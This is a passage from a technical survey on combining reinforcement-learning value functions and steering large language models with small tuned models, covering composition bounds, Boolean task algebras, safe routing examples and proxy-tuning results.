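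The training needed rises quickly with the number of modules. The theorem extends to any number of modules, with each policy raised to the power of its weight, but the network then has to learn the correction for every mixture of weights. Training a separate network for each pair doesn't solve this, because ten modules make 45 pairs but 1,013 combinations of two or more. Hunt and colleagues say that GPI may be more practical when combining many policies.

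For two modules, they also tried learning C only at equal weights and multiplying it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. At b = 0.9, this shortcut gives 36% of the equal-weight correction. It would be exact if both policies were bell curves of the same width and the correction didn't depend on the action. Neither is true in general, but the shortcut worked almost as well as the full method on everything except the moving point. It worked there too once they used the GPI score wherever it was higher than the corrected one.

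### Bounds for other ways of combining rewards

A developer may want something other than a weighted average, such as the smaller of two rewards, so that the agent scores well only when it does both tasks. Adamczyk and colleagues, whose bound for deterministic agents appeared in the last section, apply the developer's function f to the modules' Q-functions and ask on which side of the truth the result falls. For one group of functions it is never too high:

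f(Q) ≤ Q* ≤ f(Q) + C

To qualify, f must meet three conditions: f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y), f(γx) ≤ γf(x), and f of the best score is no greater than the best score after f is applied to each. If the environment is random, f must also be convex (curving upward or straight). For soft agents, the third condition uses the smoothed maximum instead. Reversing every condition gives functions for which f(Q) is never too low.

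| Combined reward | Estimate from the modules | Side of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weighted average of Q-functions | Never too low |
| Largest of the rewards (OR) | Largest Q-function | Never too high |
| Smallest of the rewards (AND) | Smallest Q-function | Never too low |
| Reward with its sign reversed (NOT) | Minus the Q-function | Never too high |

The AND estimate is optimistic in the same way as the average, and can lead to a worse result. In the hallway example, the smaller of the two modules' scores is 9 for the split room and 7.29 for the shared room, so the agent enters the split room. There it presses a button that gives a reward of 1 in one task and 0 in the other. The smaller of the two rewards is 0 at every step, so the agent gets nothing, whereas the shared room would have given it 6.75.

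Only one side of each bound can be found without extra computation. The other side depends on C, the optimal value function of a second task whose reward measures how far f(Q) is from satisfying the combined task's Bellman equation. A developer can bound C without solving that task by dividing its largest reward by 1 − γ, but at a discount of 0.99 this bound is 100 times the largest reward.

In entropy-regularised learning, an equation can replace the bound. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, by Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, extends Hunt and colleagues' theorem from weighted averages to any bounded function f of the rewards. The correction is again the optimal value function of another task, in which the agent is penalised for departing from the policy that f(Q) implies. The agent can learn this correction from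 data collected on the earlier tasks, once the developer relabels the rewards.

### Clipping a value estimate

The bounds can also speed up training on the combined task. One way is clipping, which replaces an estimate outside its bounds with the nearest value inside them. Adamczyk and colleagues tested three methods on a six-by-six maze where an agent earned reward at the left edge or the bottom edge, using the lower bound for OR that requires no extra training. They tried clipping the training targets, adding a penalty for violating the bound, and clipping the scores only when the agent chose an action.

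The penalty eliminated violations soonest. Clipping scores only when the agent chose an action also earned high rewards, but the network's unclipped scores broke the bound about as often as they did with no clipping. Either original module could already solve this task, so the clipped scores were enough to guide the agent. The reward alone would not have revealed that the underlying values were wrong.

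Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, get both sides of the bound without solving a second task. They start with any estimate Q and its soft value V, and measure how far it is from satisfying the Bellman equation:

Δ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V(s′) − Q(s, a)

The true Q*(s, a) then lies between

r(s, a) + γ × [the expected value of V(s′) + (smallest Δ)/(1 − γ)]

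and the same expression with the largest Δ. For ordinary agents, V(s) replaces Q(s, a) in the definition of Δ.

In the hallway example, the bounds computed from the averaged scores mean that the split room's true value must lie between −6.8 and 8.6, and the shared room's between −8.1 and 7.3. These ranges overlap too much to show which room is better. Clipping would lower the split room's score from 9 to 8.55, which is still higher than the shared room's. For soft agents, the range closes as training reduces Δ, so the bounds also help show when training has converged.

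They proved that clipped updates still converge to the optimal Q-function if the bounds are valid. Clipping sped up learning in a maze where half the moves went astray. It also made learning faster and steadier across 20 random starts on MountainCar, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The smallest and largest Δ should be taken over every state and action, but in MountainCar they used only those in the current batch of data. If a rare state missing from the batch has a much larger Δ, the true value could lie outside the calculated range.

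### Teams of agents

In the cases so far, a single agent controlled every action. In a team, stored values can also go wrong because each agent's results depend on what its teammates do. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, study teams that have a library of pretrained policies, with successor features for each, and are given a new objective at deployment. They compare two fixed rules. Under synchronised composition, the whole team follows whichever library policy has the highest value in the current state. Under independent composition, each agent applies GPI to its own part of the library.

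They call a rule "safe" if, from every state, the team's value on the new objective is at least that of the best library policy. This is the GPI guarantee applied to a team. The definition doesn't cover harm, so a "safe" composition may cause collisions if every policy in the library does.

Synchronised composition meets this definition for any library and any objective that the features can express, but independent composition can fail to, even when each agent's reward depends only on its own action. Zhao and Li give an example with two agents and two stages, where the agents' first actions together determine the second stage. The library policies score 287 and 213. Agent 1 chooses an action that would earn it 134 if agent 2 followed the better library policy. But agent 2 has also picked a new action, which sends both agents to a different second stage, and agent 1 gets only 93. Agent 2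 gets the 175 it expected, so the total is 268, less than the better library policy's 287.

The proof shows that the team can do worse than the best policy in the library. The abstract describes the failure as doing worse than every policy, but in the example the team still beats the weaker one. A central controller applying GPI to both agents' actions jointly would score 321, the highest possible. Joint GPI keeps the single-agent guarantee, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and five agents have 3,125. When Zhao and Li call synchronised composition the only unconditionally safe fixed rule, they are comparing it with independent composition, not with this central controller.

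The size of the loss depends on how much the agents interfere with each other. Zhao and Li had agents compete for resources in a five-by-five grid and varied the probability that two agents heading for the same cell would collide. The blocked agent lost 2 points in each collision. The table gives the average team score for two agents over 40 steps.

| Collision probability | Synchronised | Independent |
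|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| 0.5 | 31.3 | 21.0 |
| 1 | 31.2 | 7.1 |

With five agents and certain collisions, the scores were 47.3 and −37.0. When the agents' resources were far apart, independent composition was much better. With two agents, it scored 38.3, against 23.4 for synchronised composition, which can't give the agents a combination of goals that no library policy contains.

Zhao and Li's own method trains a small network to choose a library policy for each agent. It scored 31.2 with two agents and collisions certain to occur. In a simulation of 196 traffic signals, it got 518 vehicles to their destinations, compared with 368 for independent composition and 356 for synchronised composition. They argue it should never do worse than independent composition, because training starts from that rule and only raises the team's value, but they don't prove it is safe in their sense.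 In one test with a collision probability of 0.5, it scored 28.3, below the best library policy's 31.3.

Even the synchronised rule's guarantee depends on the stored values being correct. The grid's features left out the collision penalty, so the successor features did too. This did no harm while the library held four policies that kept the agents apart. Zhao and Li then added a policy that sends both agents to the same rich cells. This policy had the highest value when collisions were ignored, so the synchronised rule chose it. When collisions were certain, the team's score fell from 31.2 to 7.1. The score fell even though the four original policies were still in the library, and adding more policies didn't bring it back up.

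## Combining tasks with AND, OR and NOT

Averaging only approximates AND, and removing its error takes extra training. For OR, a fixed formula gives the exact optimal scores on some tasks without further training. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues proved this in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) for tasks that differ only in the reward for the final state, such as which object a robot has to pick up.

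### Why OR can be exact

Suppose module k has the optimal soft Q-function Q_k for its own task, and the developer gives it a weight w_k, with the weights adding up to one. The combined task rewards each final state with a smoothed maximum of the separate rewards:

r = α log Σ w_k exp(r_k/α)

A final state therefore scores well if any of the tasks rewards it. The theorem says that the same formula gives the optimal scores for the combined task in every state:

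Q = α log Σ w_k exp(Q_k/α)

The proof replaces each score Q with Z = exp(Q/α). If every action leads to one certain next state s′, the soft Bellman equation becomes

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α) × Σ π_ref(a′ | s′) Z(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the next actions and π_ref is the reference policy (choosing at random, in the simplest case). This equation is linear, so if several functions satisfy it, any weighted sum of them does too. Before the final state, all the modules satisfy the same equation, because their rewards there are the same. At the final state, the weighted sum of the modules' Z values equals the combined task's Z, because that is how the developer defined the combined reward. The weighted sum therefore satisfies the combined task's equation everywhere. That equation has only one bounded solution, so the weighted sum must be the optimal one, and taking its logarithm gives the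 formula for Q.

The modules must share the same environment, temperature and reference policy. Rewards can't be discounted, because a discount would raise the sum to the power γ and make the equation nonlinear. Actions must also have deterministic results. Van Niekerk and colleagues show why with an example in which three actions lead at random to a red, purple or blue state, and one task rewards purple while the other rewards blue.

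| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two modules' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.8 |
| b | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.8 |
| c | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |

For the task "purple or blue", action c always succeeds, but the combined scores favour a or b, which fail one time in ten. If red were a harmful state that neither module had learned to avoid, the combined agent would take a 10% risk of harm even though action c carried none.

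As the temperature falls, the weights matter less, and at zero the formula becomes the maximum of the modules' scores. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested this in a video game where an agent collects coloured squares and circles. Taking the maximum of a "purple" module and a "blue" module produced an agent that took the shortest path to any purple or blue object. At temperature 1, changing the weights on two modules changed how often the agent collected each module's object.

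OR is a bad way to add a safety module, though, because an action needs a high value from only one module. In the arm's single decision from earlier, an equal-weight OR at temperature 1 scores a collision only 0.69 points below a miss, instead of 6. The arm therefore collides 33% of the time, compared with 4.7% under averaging.

OR keeps any penalty that all the modules share, but this requires every module to have had the safety training. If each module was trained with the same penalty for passing close to a person, the combined policy is optimal for a task that includes that penalty.

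### A Boolean algebra of tasks

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, extended exact composition to AND and NOT for agents with no entropy reward. They call the final states goals, and also require each goal to earn one of two rewards, high or low. A task is then defined by which goals earn the high reward. OR takes the larger of two tasks' rewards at each goal, AND takes the smaller, and NOT swaps high and low.

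An ordinary Q-function doesn't hold enough information to combine tasks with AND. *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) uses the example of a truck that delivers waste to processing plants. Suppose the truck is carrying trash and recycling, and the nearest plant that takes trash doesn't take recycling. The trash module's scores describe how to reach that plant and contain no information about a more distant plant that takes both.

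Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore train extended Q-functions, which give each action a separate score for every goal. The score measures the action's value if the agent ends at that goal, because ending at any other goal brings a very large penalty. The agent picks the action with the highest single score across all goals.

In the example below, each step costs 0.1, and the final reward is 2 at a suitable plant and −0.1 at an unsuitable one.

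| Plant | Steps away | Trash module | Recycling module | Smaller score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash only | 2 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.75 |
| Recycling only | 2 | −0.3 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 0.75 |
| Both | 14 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Taking the smaller of the two task scores sends the truck to the plant that can process the whole load. Averaging the scores sends it to a nearby plant that can process only half the load, because a goal that satisfies only one task still gets partial credit.

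Here the smaller of the two scores is exactly the correct score for AND. Each score is the reward collected along the best route to a plant plus the final reward there, and the best route to a given plant is the same in every task. The two scores for a plant therefore differ only in the final reward, and AND takes the smaller one. The same argument works for OR and NOT. In a test with four rooms, an agent that had learned two tasks (reach a top room, reach a left room) could solve all 16 tasks that can be built from them with AND, OR and NOT.

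*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that two modules are enough for any number of goals. One treats every goal as desirable and the other treats none that way. To build any task, the developer copies the scores for the wanted goals from one module and the scores for the unwanted goals from the other. In the paper's experiments, learning more base tasks did not improve final performance.

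When transitions are random, the best route to one goal can depend on which other goals are acceptable, since the agent may end up at one of them by accident. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that some environments have a different best action for every possible set of acceptable goals, which means 65,535 sets when there are 16 goals. They also tested a grid of 16 rooms where the agent sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. Composed policies performed close to optimally when slips were rare, but got worse relative to the optimum as slips became more common. Performance fell faster with the original algebra than with the copying method, probably because each NOT combines the errors of three learned functions.

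### What NOT means for a truck

A truck carrying hazardous waste has to keep out of residential zones. In the algebra, a developer would write "a plant that takes hazardous waste AND NOT residential". But NOT changes only the final rewards, so the truck can still drive through a residential zone as long as it doesn't end its route there. No Boolean expression can fix this, because all the tasks share routes and an expression can only change the destination.

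A permanent penalty for entering residential zones wouldn't work either, because the truck has to collect waste there on other trips. The developer could add "carrying hazardous waste" to the state and apply the penalty only when it is true, but each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of states.

Leahy and colleagues give NOT a stronger meaning by counting the zones the truck enters on its way. If a route enters no labelled zone except its destination, they call it pure, and both of their versions of safety choose such a route when one exists. The versions differ when there is no pure route:

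- **Minimum violation** takes the route that enters the fewest unwanted zones, whatever their type.
- **Prioritised safety** never enters the zones that the developer has marked off-limits, and among the remaining routes takes the one that enters the fewest other zones.

Only prioritised safety prevents the truck from carrying hazardous waste through residential zones. Under minimum violation, the truck will cross one residential zone to avoid two commercial ones.

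### A hierarchy of penalties

Both versions penalize each kind of bad event more than any number of lesser ones on the same route. The developer chooses a multiplier η at least as large as the number of steps in the longest route the truck might need, then multiplies the ordinary step penalty by η once, twice or three times to set the larger penalties. The right-hand column uses a step penalty of 0.1 and η = 20.

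| Event | Multiple of the step cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 1 | −0.1 |
| Entering an unwanted zone | η | −2 |
| Entering an off-limits zone | η² | −40 |
| Ending at the intended goal when it doesn't satisfy the task | η² | −40 |
| Ending anywhere other than the intended goal | η³ | −800 |

Suppose the truck reaches a fork between two one-way roads. The left road crosses one residential zone and then takes 5 ordinary steps to the plant. The right road crosses two commercial zones and takes 15 ordinary steps. With a reward of 2 for arriving, the plant module scores left at −0.5 and right at −3.5, so the truck would go left if it used only that module. The avoidance module, trained with residential zones off-limits, scores left at −38.5 and right at −3.5. AND takes the smaller score for each road, −38.5 for left and −3.5 for right, so the truck goes right.

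The left road still scores −38.5 no matter how many modules the developer adds that score the roads as the plant module does. With averaging, adding those modules could dilute the penalty.

The multiplier can make training difficult. In a city where routes run to 500 steps, the penalties would be 0.1, 50, 25,000 and 12.5 million. Leahy and colleagues found that their penalties made it harder for policies to converge, and in one environment they added the penalties only after the agent had learned to reach its goals. They say a smaller multiplier often works in practice, but the proofs no longer apply if it is too small.

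### What is proved about the truck

Leahy and colleagues prove that these rewards produce the intended routes when transitions are deterministic and each module is exactly optimal. They also prove that AND, OR and the algebra's formula for NOT preserve minimum violation. Prioritised safety requires a separately trained avoidance module for each off-limits label. The truck therefore needs six modules, one for each of the five zone types and one for avoiding residential zones. In a city with 20 pick-up zones and 10 plants, training a separate policy for each pick-up zone and two for each plant would take 40 policies.

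The guarantee for prioritised safety has a further condition, because two avoidance modules can conflict. Leahy and colleagues showed this in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without entering zones C or D. From some squares, it can do so only by crossing a harmless zone E. Under minimum violation, the agent went through D. With separate modules for avoiding C and avoiding D, it moved back and forth between two squares forever. With one module trained to avoid both, it went through E and reached the goal.

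The loop is another form of the look-ahead problem. If the best route for avoiding C differs from the best route for avoiding D, a step along a third route is scored as if the agent will turn back afterwards. Turning back may then have the best combined score at every step.

To rule out such loops, Leahy and colleagues allow only one avoidance module at a time, though a developer can train that module to cover several labels. The alternative is to store extra routes for each set of zones the agent may need to cross, which requires knowing those sets in advance. Separate avoidance modules still worked in many of the researchers' examples without either precaution.

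The proof for prioritised safety also assumes that a route free of off-limits zones exists. If none does, the agent may loop or enter an off-limits zone. Suppose the only route to the right plant crosses one residential zone and takes 5 ordinary steps, and a wrong plant is 5 ordinary steps away. Crossing the zone scores −38.5 and stopping at the wrong plant scores −40.5, so the truck crosses the zone. The reward scheme has no good score for declining the job, so somebody must check that a safe route exists before sending the truck out.

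The experiments show that the method can work but don't measure how reliably. Leahy and colleagues used a small grid, a game with image input, and a 3D physics simulation where the agent chose a continuous force. They present example routes, such as an agent going to a square while avoiding purple objects, but no rate of violations. For the two environments that needed neural networks, they chose the best policies from four training runs, and they trained the physics agent for another million steps on the layout used in the demonstration.

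### Reaching a goal and staying safe

The smaller of two scores is exact in the Boolean algebra because both modules take the same route to each goal. It stops being exact when one module cares about the destination and the other about the journey. Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, study this case with values that record the best or worst moment of a route instead of adding up rewards. The score for reaching a goal is the best goal score at any time, the score for staying safe is the worst safety score at any time, and a route that must do both gets the smaller of the two. If V is the score of the best available route, then

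V(reach the goal and stay safe) ≤ the smaller of V(reach the goal) and V(stay safe)

The true value of doing both tasks is strictly lower than the smaller of the two separate values when no single plan achieves both of those values. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1, and the truck is at a fork where the left road leads to the plant through a residential zone and the right road circles the city safely forever. The truck can reach the plant by going left and can stay safe by going right, so both separate values are 1, and their minimum is 1. Either road fails one of the requirements, so the true value of doing both is −1. A developer who checked only the two modules' values would wrongly conclude that the truck could do the job safely.

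OR doesn't have this problem, because an agent that needs to do only one of two tasks can follow whichever plan is better. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the value of the OR task is exactly the larger of the two tasks' values.

For AND, they derive an exact formula by rewriting the task. "Reach the goal and always stay safe" is equivalent to "stay safe until you reach a goal state from which you can stay safe forever". Let g(s) be the goal score of state s, q(s) its safety score, and V_safe(s) the value of staying safe forever from there. The value of the full task then satisfies

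V(s) = the smaller of q(s) and [the larger of the best V(s′) and min(g(s), V_safe(s))]

where s′ is a state the agent can move to next. The last term makes the agent consider what happens after it arrives. If the truck can reach a plant safely but can leave only through a residential zone, and isn't allowed to park there, V_safe is −1 at the plant and arriving there doesn't count as success.

The parts also can't be trained independently, because V_safe appears in the equation for V. The developer must either finish the safety module first and train the task module against it, or train both together. A plant module trained alone learns about its own best route. If that route is unsafe, no rule for combining final scores can recover the safe route, which the module never learned.

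Sharpless and colleagues train all the values together with a method they call VDPPO. One neural network estimates every value and another chooses the actions, and each value's training uses the current estimates of the values it depends on. In simulation, the method reliably guided an agent to as many as 128 targets in a fixed order while avoiding buildings. It also had the highest success rate of the five methods they compared on herding, delivery and robot-arm tasks. They also tested it on real drones working with a four-legged robot, and the team completed deliveries without crashing.

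If the agent may visit its goals in any order, N goals and one safety condition require 2^N values, so ten goals require 1,024. The formulas also assume deterministic transitions, and become inequalities if transitions are random.

### Knowing the value is not enough

Even the exact value doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish its task. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. The agent can move to either state at any step and has to reach state 1 eventually. Staying in state 0 has the highest possible score, because the agent can still reach state 1 later. An agent that always picks a highest-scoring action may therefore stay in state 0 forever. Ordinary discounting avoids this by making later success worth less.

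Their solution gives the agent a deadline, the shortest time in which the best score is still achievable, and the agent acts to meet it. The resulting policy depends on the agent's history as well as its current state, since the agent must remember how much time is left and which parts of the task it has done.

A safety filter built from the same values lets another policy act freely unless its next action would make success impossible, in which case the filter replaces that action. Because the filter overrides the policy rather than averaging with it, a high task score can't outweigh the safety condition. In a test with a small drone, a filter that enforced only safety kept the drone safe but caused it to fail the rest of its instructions. With a filter for the full task, including safety, the drone stayed safe and followed the rest of its instructions.

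### Safe parts that gain a forbidden capability

All these methods combine modules that control the same agent, so each module could already have taken the harmful action. A different problem arises when combining systems makes a new action possible. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two systems may be able to reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone.

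Spera describes each system by its capabilities and by rules for what those capabilities make possible in combination. A system is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden. The only rule is that having both u₁ and u₂ makes f possible. A system with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe because it cannot use the rule. A system that combines them has both, so it can do f.

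This can happen only if some rule needs at least two capabilities at once. If every rule let a single capability unlock another, each thing the combined system could do would already be possible for one of its parts alone. Spera says that the example is deliberately simple and that researchers in logic and computer security already knew of the effect. The paper's contribution is to state the effect for AI systems built from separate agents and tools.

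The theorem is about capabilities and contains no rewards or policies, so it doesn't explain why a robot arm controlled by averaged values hits an obstacle, or predict how often a combined system would use f. It does mean that even if a developer combined two modules' scores perfectly, a safety check on each module alone could miss an action that only the combination makes possible.

Rules that need several capabilities are common in practice. Spera examined 900 multi-step tasks from two public collections of AI tool use and found that 42.6% included at least one step that needed several capabilities together. These steps weren't safety failures. For one of the collections, an automated rule identified the dependencies.

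Developers can avoid the failure by checking the pooled capabilities of the whole system. Spera proves that a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. In the counterexample, that set is u₁ and u₂. The developer has to repeat the check whenever an agent gains a tool, and the check can find only dangers that follow from the rules the developer has written.

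## A small chat model steering a large base model

Writing text is simpler than routing a truck in that each token leads to exactly one next state and the usual training doesn't discount later rewards. Exact composition with OR required both conditions. They also let Rafailov and colleagues treat a language model's logits as a soft Q-function. A developer can then add what a small model learned in safety training to a large model that has had none.

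### From logits to values

A language model's logits give its probabilities by the same formula that gives a soft agent its policy at temperature 1, with l(s, a), the logit of token a after the text s, in place of Q(s, a). The soft value V(s) is then the log-sum-exp of the logits. To be a soft Q-function, the logits must also satisfy the soft Bellman equation for some reward. Rafailov and colleagues find that reward by solving the equation for it:

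r(s, a) = l(s, a) − V(s with a attached)

If "Sure" has a logit of 2 and the text that follows it has a soft value of 2.5, the reward for "Sure" is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The last token has no later value to subtract, so its reward is its logit. The same construction works even for a model trained only to predict web pages.

Raw logits also have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every logit in one state changes the Q-function and the reward but leaves the probabilities alone. Comparing a tuned model with its reference model avoids this problem, because probabilities have a fixed scale. For a model tuned with penalty weight β, the soft equations give

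β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s with a attached) − V(s)

The left side is β times the log-ratio, and the right side is the advantage, which measures how much the token improves the expected result. Summing over a whole response cancels the intermediate values, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The summed log-ratios therefore rank complete responses to a prompt in the same order as the reward.

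Rafailov and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a small model trained on preferences between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The altered words stood out in the log-ratios, although the training data had no labels for individual words. This is only one example, but *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used the same relationship for training, fitting a model's log-ratios to estimated values for each step of a solution. Three rounds of this training raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.6% to 80.6%.

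### Whose continuations the module assumes

A developer can compute the log-ratio for any text by running the tuned and untuned small models on it, then add the result to a third model's logits. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to imitate fine-tuning a large model. The small model doesn't have to be tuned with reinforcement learning, because any tuned model is optimal for a reward equal to its own log-ratio.

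But the log-ratio includes the value of the text after each token, and that value assumes the small model's continuations. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, give the exact correction for the model being steered. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, the amount to add to a token's logit is

log of the average of exp(r/β), taken over that model's own continuations after the token

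where r is the reward for the finished response.

For example, suppose safety training gives a reward of 3 for refusing and 0 for answering, and β is 1. Before tuning, a small and a large model both start their response to a harmful request with "I" 20% of the time and "Sure" 80% of the time. "Sure" always leads to an answer. After "I", the large model refuses 80% of the time but the small one only 10%, because the small one more often writes something like "I would start by".

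The correct addition to "I" for the large model is 2.79, but the small model's log-ratio adds only 1.07 relative to "Sure", because "I" seldom leads to a refusal in the small model.

| Large model | Opens with "I" | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 20% | 16% |
| Tuned directly, to the optimum | 80% | 79% |
| Steered by the small model's log-ratio | 42% | 42% |

The steered model refuses about half as often as the directly tuned one, even though both small models meet the theory's requirements exactly. Swapping what the two models tend to write after "I" reverses the error, so that the steered model refuses 55% of the time and the directly tuned one 29%.

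Weighting whole responses by the ratio of the small models' probabilities would remove the error in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues start from this rule, but applying it exactly would require summing over every possible response, so they rescale the probabilities at each token instead.

*CPT* (2024) addresses a related mismatch, in which the small model is trained alone but used alongside a large one. It adds the frozen large model's logits during training too, so that the small model learns from the combination's errors. This probably makes the small model less portable, since it is fitted to one particular large model.

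### Proxy-tuning

The best-known test of the idea is proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, applied to Meta's Llama 2 models. These came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and each size had an untuned base version and a chat version. At every token, proxy-tuning computes

steered logits = large base logits + small chat logits − small base logits

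and then converts the result to probabilities as usual. Liu and colleagues used the 7B pair to steer the 13B and 70B base models, and compared the results with the official chat models of those sizes.

In the ToxiGen test, the model continues a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier checks whether the continuation is toxic. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues ran it both as multiple choice and with free answers, and two other classifiers scored the free answers for truth and informativeness.

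| Model | Toxic | Multiple choice correct | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 0.0% | 55.9% | – | 81.3% |
| 13B base | 70.4% | 38.6% | 56.9% | 49.1% |
| 13B steered | 0.1% | 57.4% | 90.5% | 82.0% |
| 13B chat | 0.0% | 61.6% | 87.3% | 80.4% |
| 70B base | 67.4% | 42.3% | 60.0% | 53.9% |
| 70B steered | 0.0% | 59.2% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat | 0.0% | 68.3% | 85.8% | 79.6% |

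The small model's avoidance of toxic text survived almost completely. The test used 2,800 prompts, so a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 900. The steered and chat models all score at or near zero, so these scores can't be used to rank them. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the steered model declines to continue the list and objects to the statements.

Across five measures, proxy-tuning closed an average of 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B and 88% at 70B, but results varied widely between measures. At 70B, it closed the whole gap on toxicity and 97% of it on open-ended instructions, but only 65% on multiple-choice truthfulness and 53% on arithmetic. The steered model beat the chat model on true and informative answers, closing 121% of the gap, which raises the average.

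Steering can produce a refusal even when the base model gives one a low probability. In another experiment, the small expert had learned to put its final answer to a mathematics problem after four hash signs, a format the large model had never been trained to use. The steered models used it more than 99.7% of the time. On ToxiGen, steering changed the base model's most likely token at about a quarter of positions, most often near the start, where the response's direction is set.

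However, the steered model can perform worse than the small expert alone. With a 7B coding expert, the steered 13B model solved 65.7% of one set of programming problems, while the expert alone solved 68.9%. On a second set, the steered model solved 42.8% and the expert 53.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general training helps little once the expert has specialised, so adding the difference between the large and small base models can make results worse.

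### True answers and evasive answers

Surprisingly, the steered model is more truthful than a model of the same size that Meta tuned directly. One possible reason is that it gives more evasive answers, which avoid making false claims. The share of answers that were true but uninformative is the table's second-to-last column minus its last column.

| Model | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.8% | 6.1% |
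| Steered | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Chat | 6.9% | 6.2% |

Steering raised this share by about one percentage point over the base model, while truthfulness rose by more than 30 points, so evasion explains very little of that gain. Evasion explains more of the steered models' lead over the chat models. At 13B, uninformative answers make up half of the 3.2-point lead, and the other half is about 13 questions, which could be chance. At 70B, answers that are both true and informative make up 5.5 of the 6.5 points.

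Liu and colleagues suggest that steering preserves knowledge that direct tuning damages. The multiple-choice results count against this as a full explanation, because the steered 70B model scored 9 points below the chat model on questions that a model can't evade.

Mitchell and colleagues' experiments also suggest that something besides knowledge is involved. They used GPT-4 to count factual errors and found that combining a small tuned model with a large base model gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factuality from the small tuned model to the large tuned one. The large model's knowledge therefore carries over, but in that test steering didn't preserve more of it than direct tuning did.

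Style probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The words that steering promoted most on TruthfulQA came from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth", which challenge a question's premise. Challenging the premise is often right on a test made of misleading questions, and it doesn't require the model to know more. Steering also promoted the phrase "I cannot provide". When Liu and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio by a number between 0.2 and 2, truthfulness rose with the multiplier, while informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then fell. They attribute the fall to the model declining to answer more often, so if a developer turns up the safety module, some of the extra truthfulness may come from answering fewer questions.

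A system prompt also complicates the comparison with the base model. On TruthfulQA, the small chat model received an instruction before the question to be honest and not to share false information, but the two base models didn't. The added log-ratio therefore includes the effects of both this prompt and training, and Liu and colleagues say the prompt improves the chat models' results dramatically. The official chat models had the same prompt, so it doesn't explain the steered model's lead over them.

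### Steering across model families

Proxy-tuning requires all the models to share a vocabulary, because it adds and subtracts scores token by token. Models from different developers usually split text into different tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by converting each model into one that predicts the next byte, which in English is usually a single character. The method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would produce each byte, then applies the proxy-tuning formula to bytes.

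In one experiment, a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steered Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model answered 76.6% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 55.3% for the base model and 51.9% for the small expert. On a general knowledge test, it scored 59.5%, while the base model scored 27.8% and the small expert 35.2%. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the small expert's 33.5%, but the base model had scored below 1%. These results show that the effects of a small model's tuning can transfer to a model from another family. However, the tests measure skill and helpfulness, and refusals might transfer less well.

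*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) also combines models from different families, but without adding logits. The large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small chat model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. About 10% of the finished text comes from the small model. In a comparison on 11 benchmarks, the method beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points in each of three model families.

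The threshold works because base models tend to have low confidence at the points where chat training would change their output. A threshold of 0.5 catches over 80% of those points. The missed points matter for safety because if a base model starts a harmful answer with 80% confidence, the small model isn't used. Proxy-tuning, by contrast, applies the small model's adjustment at every token. Fei and colleagues found that nudging made base models much safer on a set of safety prompts, but they measured this with GPT-4o ratings, which can't show whether the improvement came from refusals or from harmless answers.

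### Adding the same bias at every token

Cohen and colleagues test how much of the ideal correction a much simpler module can reproduce. The module is a single list with one number for each token in the vocabulary, and they add the same list to the model's logits at every step. To learn the list, they sample responses from the unmodified model, score each one, and estimate how much each token contributes to a high score.

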